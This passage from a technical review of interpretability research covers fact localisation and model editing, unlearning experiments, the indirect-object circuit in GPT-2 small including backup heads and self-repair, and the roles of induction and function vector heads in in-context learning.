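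The 16 heads initially looked special because adding vectors to them worked much better than adding vectors to 16 random heads (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vectors, so a head with a poor classifier may also get a poor vector. It may then look unimportant only because its edit was badly made.

Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each place by training small weight changes, restricted to the chosen heads, to make the truthful answers more likely relative to the untruthful ones. Training the original 16 heads worked about as well as training all of them, but so did training many of the random sets of 16. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each matched the model with all heads trained, though none of the five had a particularly accurate classifier.

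Location still made some difference, since edits to the other 19 heads worked less well. But if an edit to any one of about a fifth of heads can work, success at one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there. The experiment edited attention heads to change a broad tendency, so it doesn't directly test whether MLPs store individual facts. In both cases, though, a random location is a fair comparison only if the researcher has tried as hard to make the edit work there.

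### Removing knowledge from known weights

In an ordinary model nobody knows where a fact is stored, so a failed test could always mean that the localisation method picked the wrong weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by deciding the location in advance. They studied unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest, and used question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors.

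They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 90% of the pairs. They then taught each model the remaining pairs by changing only a random 10% of its value vectors, the weights through which each MLP neuron contributes to the residual stream. Finally, they tried to remove the knowledge of those remaining pairs by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Updating the right vectors gave no detectable advantage over updating the wrong ones. The researchers tried four unlearning methods on both models and measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention in two ways. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (all *p* > 0.3). On Llama, for example, one method scored 0.625 with the wrong vectors and 0.619 with the right ones. The researchers also trained each region to reproduce the MLP outputs the model had produced before it learned the last batch, and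 the wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones.

This also helps explain why they found three existing localisation methods no better than random choice at picking vectors to update. On Llama, the best method scored 0.525 and random selection averaged 0.529. Lee and colleagues had to adapt two of the methods to work with value vectors, which may have put those two at a disadvantage, but the experiment with known locations doesn't depend on any of the three.

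However, these scores measure only what a model reveals straight after unlearning. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the knowledge could come back. They taught OLMo models invented personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then compared several unlearning methods with an "oracle" method that knew which weights to change.

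Each method's targeting score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight holding the details to be removed shows more sign of editing than one that doesn't, so chance is 0.5. When the methods removed email addresses from the 1-billion-parameter model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, against 0.915 for the oracle. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle. An unlearning method can evidently change what the model says while mostly missing the weights that hold the information.

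The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then repeatedly prompted them for the supposedly forgotten addresses. The oracle's model leaked the fewest of them. This suggests that editing the right weights can make removal last longer, even if doing so isn't needed to change the immediate answer. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so its advantage may not come entirely from choosing better weights to edit.

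Both experiments planted information in scattered weights chosen at random. They are good tests of whether the location matters once it is known, but they don't show where ordinary training puts a fact.

### Rewording the prompt

If a fact is stored in one place, tracing should find about the same place however the prompt is worded. Benz and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL with a few prompts. For the Eiffel Tower, the traced layer was 16 with "is in the middle of", 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, three wordings gave layers 18, 14 and 14.

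They describe similar patterns for other facts but give no statistics, and they say the variation needs proper study. The layers also tended to fall in the same general region. Meng and colleagues' evidence for MLPs came from restoring about ten layers at once, so shifts of four to eight layers are consistent with a broad middle-layer site. But the shifts make it risky to trace one prompt and treat the peak as the layer that holds the fact.

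It is clearer why wording matters in masked diffusion models. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that the first attention layer of LLaDA copies information about the relation's wording to the subject's position, and that the early MLPs then use the combined information to look up the fact. Different wordings therefore produce different lookup keys. An ordinary left-to-right model can't copy information back to the subject from words that come after it, so the finding doesn't explain the GPT-2 XL results, where much of the rewording came after the name.

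### What an edit leaves unchanged

An edit that replaced a stored fact should also change other answers that depend on it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a benchmark called RippleEdits. It counts only successful edits, and only follow-up questions that the model could answer beforehand or whose underlying facts it could state. One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The table shows GPT-2 XL's accuracy on four of the six kinds of follow-up question.

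| Test | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Indirect mentions of the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same | 37.6% | 39.1% |

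The edits carried over to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. But they also changed the answers in the last row of the table, which should have stayed the same. CounterFact's specificity score doesn't measure this damage because it is based on prompts about different subjects. A likely cause is that ROME's key identifies the subject and contains little about the question, so the edit may affect the model's answers whenever the name appears.

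Results were worse still for some popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update. Newer editors haven't solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, for 100 edits to popular subjects, AlphaEdit scored 21% on logical generalisation and 0% on indirect mentions of the subject.

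*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains of reasoning that include an edited fact. With GPT-J, every editing method did much better on two-step questions than on those with three or four steps, and accuracy fell as the number of edits involved increased.

An edit could change the stored fact and still produce these failures, because the model might have memorised a consequence of the fact separately, and the edit would leave that memory unchanged. However, separate memories can't easily explain most of the ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues examined in LLaMA 7B. The model kept its old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, for example by calling the answer unknown, and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

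When the researchers left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than it did with ROME. With the fact in the prompt, the model inferred many consequences that it missed after the edit, so limited reasoning ability doesn't fully explain those misses.

Edits can also fail on the question they were meant to fix. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, introduced QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from existing question-answering datasets. They edited models to correct their wrong answers, then let the models respond freely and had another language model judge the answers. Across six editing methods, Llama 2 7B answered correctly 38.5% of the time. Under the scoring used in earlier editing papers, average success was about 96%.

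The 38.5% average understates how well locate-and-edit methods perform, because it includes two methods that store edits in separate modules and scored very low. ROME scored 58.5% on Llama 2 7B and 69.1% on Llama 3 8B, still well below its 95.5% and 98.7% under the older scoring.

Much of the gap comes from how earlier tests were run. They gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it produced the later ones, and cut off its response at the length of the right answer. In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model's own output determined where the response ended. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Some failures on QAEdit therefore come from not stopping in the right place, and are weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

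### Whether tracing was answering a different question

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights will alter the answer. They see no reason why these should be the same place, and they don't conclude that causal tracing is useless.

This is a reasonable defence of tracing as a measurement. Tracing can show that the middle layers at the last subject token pass on information the answer depends on, and a successful edit at another layer doesn't contradict that.

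Tracing can also help researchers design editors. Guo and colleagues used their finding about lookup keys to build a diffusion-model editor that averages over several partly hidden versions of a sentence. On questions that ask for an edited fact in reverse, it raised LLaDA's accuracy from 22.4% to 63.2%, while published editors designed for left-to-right models raised it by less than three points. Here, knowing what the key contained was more useful than knowing which layer had the largest effect.

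But the defence undercuts Meng and colleagues' use of edits to confirm their tracing results. If tracing and editing test different things, ROME's success can't count as evidence for those results.

It also leaves the claim about storage less well supported than the claim about information flow. An activation at the middle layers can carry a fact that earlier weights supplied, or that many layers supplied together. Showing that particular weights store the fact would require further evidence, such as that equally well-optimised edits elsewhere fail, or that erasing the fact there prevents it from coming back. Boglioni and colleagues could test this kind of erasure only because they had chosen the weights themselves. Ordinary training leaves no independent record of where a fact is stored.

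## Choosing the right name: the attention-head circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 small has to pick out a name that is already in the prompt. Fact recall, by contrast, requires a model to supply something that isn't in the prompt. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification. Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name appears twice, is the subject.

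The researchers generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads carry out a version of this procedure.

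### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching to find these heads. Unlike ordinary activation patching, this method tests one connection at a time by restricting a patch's effect to the route from one head to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the logits or the queries, keys or values of later heads. Each test needs the original sentence and a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Kate gave an apple to", which has no right answer.

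1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run the original again, but take the chosen head's output from the three-name sentence and freeze every other head at its original output. Save the value that the receiver now has.
3. Run the original once more with that saved value in the receiver, and let everything after it run as usual.

If the logit difference falls sharply, the connection matters. The MLP blocks are not frozen in step 2, so a "direct" connection between two heads can still pass through them.

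### The sentence, head by head

The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the logits, but it is easier to follow forwards. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in block 9, counting from 0.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
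| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

At "went", the two previous-token heads read the word before it and record that it was "John". Path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" identified these heads. On sequences of random tokens, they also attended to the previous token more than any other head did, so they do the same job outside this task.

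At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one and write a signal that the name is a repeat. The induction heads detect the repeat indirectly, by attending to "went", which the previous-token heads have marked as following "John". Elsewhere, induction heads help a model continue a repeated phrase, which here would mean predicting "went". In this circuit their output seems to be a second signal that "John" is a repeat, though Wang and colleagues didn't work out how later heads use it. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention is more diffuse.

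The S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) bring this information to the final "to". They write into the name movers' queries, which makes the name movers attend less to "John". When the researchers patched all four of these connections at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one identifying the name to avoid and the other its position. To separate the signals, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences that made one or both signals wrong. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

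| | Correct position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These numbers roughly fit the sum 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, where *p* is 1 for a correct position and −1 for an inverted one, and *t* is 1 for a correct name, 0 for a random one and −1 for an inverted one. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. With both signals inverted, the model favours "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary".

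The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Giving these heads the wrong position did at least 88% as much damage as giving it to the S-inhibition heads, while giving them the wrong name did less than 8% as much. The S-inhibition heads may read the name directly from the second "John".

The name movers then attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise her logit. The researchers found these heads by path patching directly to the logits. To check that the heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

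The negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower her logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this might protect the model from overconfidence. *Copy Suppression* (2023) supports this for head 10.7, which plays a similar role in ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the context, the head lowers that word's logit. This account explains 76.9% of the head's impact.

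### Size and scores

The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Counting each head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it, they make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Neither figure includes the MLP blocks, which the researchers left running throughout. Removing every MLP block after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit relies on parts of the model that it doesn't explain.

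Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a gap of 0.46. A simpler 13-head version with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so faithfulness is no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

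Their second criterion, completeness, was meant to tell such circuits apart. A circuit is complete if removing the same heads from it and from the full model has similar effects. The 13-head version fails when its name movers are removed, because the full model has backups and the circuit doesn't. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps between the circuit and the full model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The smaller circuit did about as badly. One of the sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and such mixtures make it hard to tell what the circuit is missing.

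The third criterion, minimality, requires every head to contribute something. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, given a suitable choice of other heads to remove first. This threshold is low enough that head 9.0 met it even though, with all the other name-moving and negative heads gone, removing it lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

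### Backup heads and self-repair

The researchers did not expect to find backup heads. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching with the name movers removed and found other heads compensating for the loss. They kept the eight with the largest effects. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two mainly attend to the subject.

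*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that head 10.6 already attends to the indirect object in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Once the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of redundancy for the same task, in the form of rival subgraphs that don't depend on damage to another part.

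McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts and removed one layer's attention or MLP output at a time. When they removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and later MLPs that normally lowered the top answer's logit did so less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

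Wang and colleagues suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit. They define

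$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Removing a helpful head sometimes even raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this repair is a by-product of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S′*, and the remaining logits grow:

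$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, although no later component has responded to the head's removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

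They also traced some of the repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's effect and do so less once the head is removed. Which neurons do this varies with the prompt. For one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

The negative name movers can produce the same effect. If the name movers stop raising Mary's logit, head 10.7 has less to suppress, and the resulting recovery looks like repair. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of self-repair in a narrow task to this mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and argues that apparent repair reflects opposition already present in the intact model. On the name task, all seven heads that fit its proposed law provide this kind of opposition. But weaker opposition elsewhere can't by itself explain why head 10.6 triples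 its own contribution.

Layers in larger models often counteract each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern doesn't explain its backup heads.

Removing heads one at a time understates the name movers' importance and can miss the backups. Path patching to the logits avoids some of this problem by freezing the other heads, but then it can't detect dormant backups.

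Rushing and Nanda think circuit research can still work in most cases despite self-repair. A few parts matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. Borderline parts are more likely to be misclassified.

"Backup" may also be a misleading name. Rushing and Nanda observed these heads moving names in ordinary text with no part of the model removed. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names. They suggest that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers usually act first and remove it. This wouldn't explain every part of the circuit, since induction and previous-token heads don't seem to have backups.

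### Sentences that break the circuit

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The model then ranked the subject above the correct name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%.

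This confirms that repetition matters, but the model still preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of the harder sentences, where the simple procedure would have discarded both names. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a stricter variant with three mentions of Mary and two of John. A circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should then answer "John".

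The circuit can also fail on ordinary sentences from the original task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for the worst cases. They measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The prompts in matched pairs differed only in their names, while those in mixed pairs could also differ in place and object.

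| KL divergence | Matched pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 5.15 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 9.25 |
| Worst pair | 8.83 | 14.64 |

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prefer the mixed pairs, because choosing between two names shouldn't depend on where the people went or what one gave the other. But the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and in the worst cases with mixed pairs, the circuit's top prediction was usually "them" rather than the wrong name. The high average divergence also shows that these pairs disrupt the circuit on almost every input, so they provide little evidence about rare failures.

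The matched pairs provide better evidence against the circuit. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital and Steven gives someone a kiss. The model's top prediction is "Alicia", while the circuit's is "Steven". The circuit repeats the subject in all ten of the worst matched cases the paper lists.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, since "kiss" and "necklace" gave especially poor results. Eight of those ten cases involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, but all ten also use the phrase "had a lot of fun", so the wording may matter at least as much. A circuit that completes ranges of years did not fail this badly, and its worst score on matched pairs was only 0.60.

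### Different circuits for different prompts

An average over many sentences can also hide differences in how the model handles them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For each attention head involved, their method finds a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would change where the head attends. It then repeats this step for the heads that sent those signals. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges.

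The test used 3,000 prompts built from 15 wordings. Half the prompts named the indirect object first ("Mary and John … John gave") and half named the subject first ("John and Mary … John gave"). Grouping the circuits by how many signals they shared split GPT-2 small's circuits cleanly into two families by name order. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped mainly by wording, and in the larger Gemma-2 2B neither name order nor wording produced a clear split.

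Head 9.9 moves the name in both GPT-2 families, but the signals that shape its query differ greatly between them. In a typical subject-first sentence, four heads mark the indirect object as the second item in a pair, and 9.9's query matches that mark. When the indirect object comes first, it isn't the second item, so the model uses more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues treat the descriptions of these signals as suggestive because a language model wrote them.

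Wang and colleagues' account would predict some of this difference. The name movers have to avoid the second name in one order and the first name in the other, so their position signal should change. The families could therefore at least partly reflect one procedure with different inputs.

Makou and colleagues warn against inferring separate mechanisms from different edges alone. In some cases two heads did nearly the same job, with head 3.2 receiving almost the same signal in one family as head 4.7 did in the other. They recommend testing each circuit on the other family's prompts. If the circuit from one name order also worked on the other, the two families would be much weaker evidence that GPT-2 solves the task in two ways.

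## Learning from examples in the prompt: the attention heads involved

Induction heads help GPT-2 small complete names. They are also one of the main explanations researchers have proposed for in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights.

"In-context learning" refers to two abilities that seem to depend on different attention heads. One is few-shot learning, where the prompt gives several examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", and the model has to complete the last one. The other is the ability to predict later words in any long text better than earlier ones, because the model has more context to draw on.

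### Copying what came next

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then some other material, then A again. Induction predicts that B will come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can do this:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to A and records in the residual stream that the preceding token was A.
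2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer computes a query for "preceded by A". This matches the key at B, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises B's logit.

One ordinary attention layer can't do this, because its key at B would depend only on B, which contains no information about the token before it. With two layers, the rule works for any A and B, so a model can repeat a sequence that never appeared in its training data. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a second version in GPT-2, in which the first head copies the position of the earlier A and the induction head attends to the position after it.

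Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the two-head account in two-layer models without MLPs. It replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss this preserved. Attending exactly one token back preserved 99% for the previous-token head. The simple rule preserved about 65% for the induction head, and extending it to also match the two preceding tokens added 10 percentage points. So even in these small models, the induction head does somewhat more than follow the simple rule.

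To find induction heads, researchers usually give the model a random sequence of *N* tokens twice in a row. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define a head's induction score by averaging over the second copy:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A(N+k \to k+1)$$

where $A(p \to q)$ is the head's attention from position *p* to position *q*. For the sequence A B C D A B C D, *N* is 4, and the score averages the attention from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. If these weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

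This score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had the right attention pattern but lowered that logit.

### The evidence in small and large models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. Early in training, this difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction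 heads.

Two experiments on small models tested whether these heads cause in-context learning. In the first, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which removes the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

Researchers ablated attention heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, induction heads clearly contributed, but the researchers were less sure that these heads accounted for most of it, because MLPs can combine the outputs of several heads in complicated ways.

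Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so the evidence for those models is mostly correlational. It also rests on only about 15 snapshots of each model during training. They pointed out that induction heads might form when models learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce other mechanisms at the same time.

Some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy text literally. In one test, each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and ended in a number set by that combination of categories, such as "March fish: 0" or "blue pear: 3". One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination as the current one. This shows that an induction head can follow an abstract pattern, but the test doesn't measure how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such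 heads.

After the early jump, the measured fall in loss was also oddly constant, at about 0.4 nats in every model from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models gained most of their advantage over smaller ones within the first ten tokens, so a measure that starts at the 50th token misses it.

Later ablations show that induction heads matter in larger models, at least for copying. Bajaj and colleagues gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them. Some of the models clearly favoured the word that had followed it in the list, and removing induction heads greatly weakened this preference in all of them. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, that word's probability was 0.42% with one induction head removed and 0.014% with 30 removed. Removing random heads usually raised the probability. The decline from removing induction heads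 was fairly gradual, and removing them from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect, so copying in these models seems to depend on many heads.

Simple induction also doesn't determine which token to predict when the current one has had several successors. For example, a text might mention the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then return to the Alamo and repeat "San". In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found that an early induction head in Qwen2.5 1.5B attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while a later one favoured "Antonio".

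The later heads depend on earlier heads that gather the surrounding context. When the researchers removed one of these earlier heads, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed previous occurrences of the current token, but it almost lost the ability to select the ones from the right context. On artificial sequences that require this selection, removing all the induction heads reduced the performance of the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance.

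### Heads that carry the task

A model can't complete "hot: cold, big: small, tall:" by copying alone, because "short" isn't in the prompt. In 2023, two groups independently proposed that models condense the examples into a vector that represents the task. Todd and colleagues called it a function vector, and Hendel and colleagues called it a task vector.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, explain how Todd's method finds the heads that carry this vector:

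1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task and average each head's output.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much the right answer's probability rises.

For a head *a* with average output $\bar a$ and a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ whose right answer is *y*, the function vector score is

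$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where *f*(·)[*y*] is the probability that the model gives *y*. If replacing one head's output raises the probability of "short" from 0.05 to 0.20, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over many prompts and tasks.

The function vector is the sum of the top-scoring heads' average outputs. Adding it to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt with no examples, such as "tall:", can make the model perform the task. Averaging over many prompts removes most of the information about particular words, so the vector seems to represent the task rather than a stored answer.

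Following Todd's group, Yin and Steinhardt treated the top 2% of heads as function vector heads, which is about 3 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small or 20 of the 1,024 in Llama 2 7B. The 2% cutoff is a convention, and a task might need more or fewer heads.

### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

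Removing many heads of one kind could therefore also remove heads that do the other job. To avoid this, the researchers repeated each ablation while sparing the top 2% of heads of the other kind. They removed 1% to 20% of a model's heads and tested the model on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

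The result reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew.

The few-shot comparison somewhat favours function vector heads because researchers choose them by how much they improve answers to few-shot tasks, whereas they choose induction heads only by where the heads attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another, but the two sets contain similar kinds of task. Still, this bias can't explain why removing induction heads from the larger models did no more harm than removing random ones.

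Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction first makes function vectors easier to learn.

### Why the two measures disagree

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on the same data. One was an ordinary transformer, another started with four layers and grew during training by copying blocks of layers, and the third ran one block of layers twice in every pass. The researchers removed 9% of each model's heads, all of one kind, and measured the damage at each position in a text. Like Yin and Steinhardt, they spared the top 2% of the other kind.

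After the first few tokens, removing function vector heads raised the loss by an amount that largely levelled off. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. This helps explain why the two measures disagree, as a case with invented numbers shows:

| Heads removed | Loss added at token 50 | Loss added at token 500 | Reduction in the fall from 50 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
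| Function vector heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Removing function vector heads does more damage at both positions but doesn't change the difference between the positions, so by this measure in-context learning is unaffected. Olsson and colleagues had found a related effect in small models without MLPs, where ablating most of the heads that weren't induction heads made the models look better at in-context learning. This is perhaps because the ablations damaged ordinary prediction, which left more room for context to improve it.

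The relative importance of the two kinds of head also depends on the model. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually did more damage than removing function vector heads. In the ordinary model, function vector heads stayed more important throughout a context of 4,096 tokens. For few-shot tasks, function vector heads mattered more in all three models.

Copying layers may help explain why the grown model relies more on induction. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

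The kind of few-shot task may matter too. Bajaj and colleagues built few-shot prompts where each example was a list of 14 letters, repeated once. Removing induction heads from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B hurt performance more than removing random heads. But this task is to copy a sequence in order, which induction heads do best. The experiment also didn't exclude function vector heads from removal, so it doesn't directly contradict Yin and Steinhardt's result.

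### Training models to do more induction

If induction heads drive in-context learning, strengthening them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed short snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. The snippets were frequent at first, then gradually decreased to none by the end of training. The comparison models were trained on natural text alone, with the same amount of computation.

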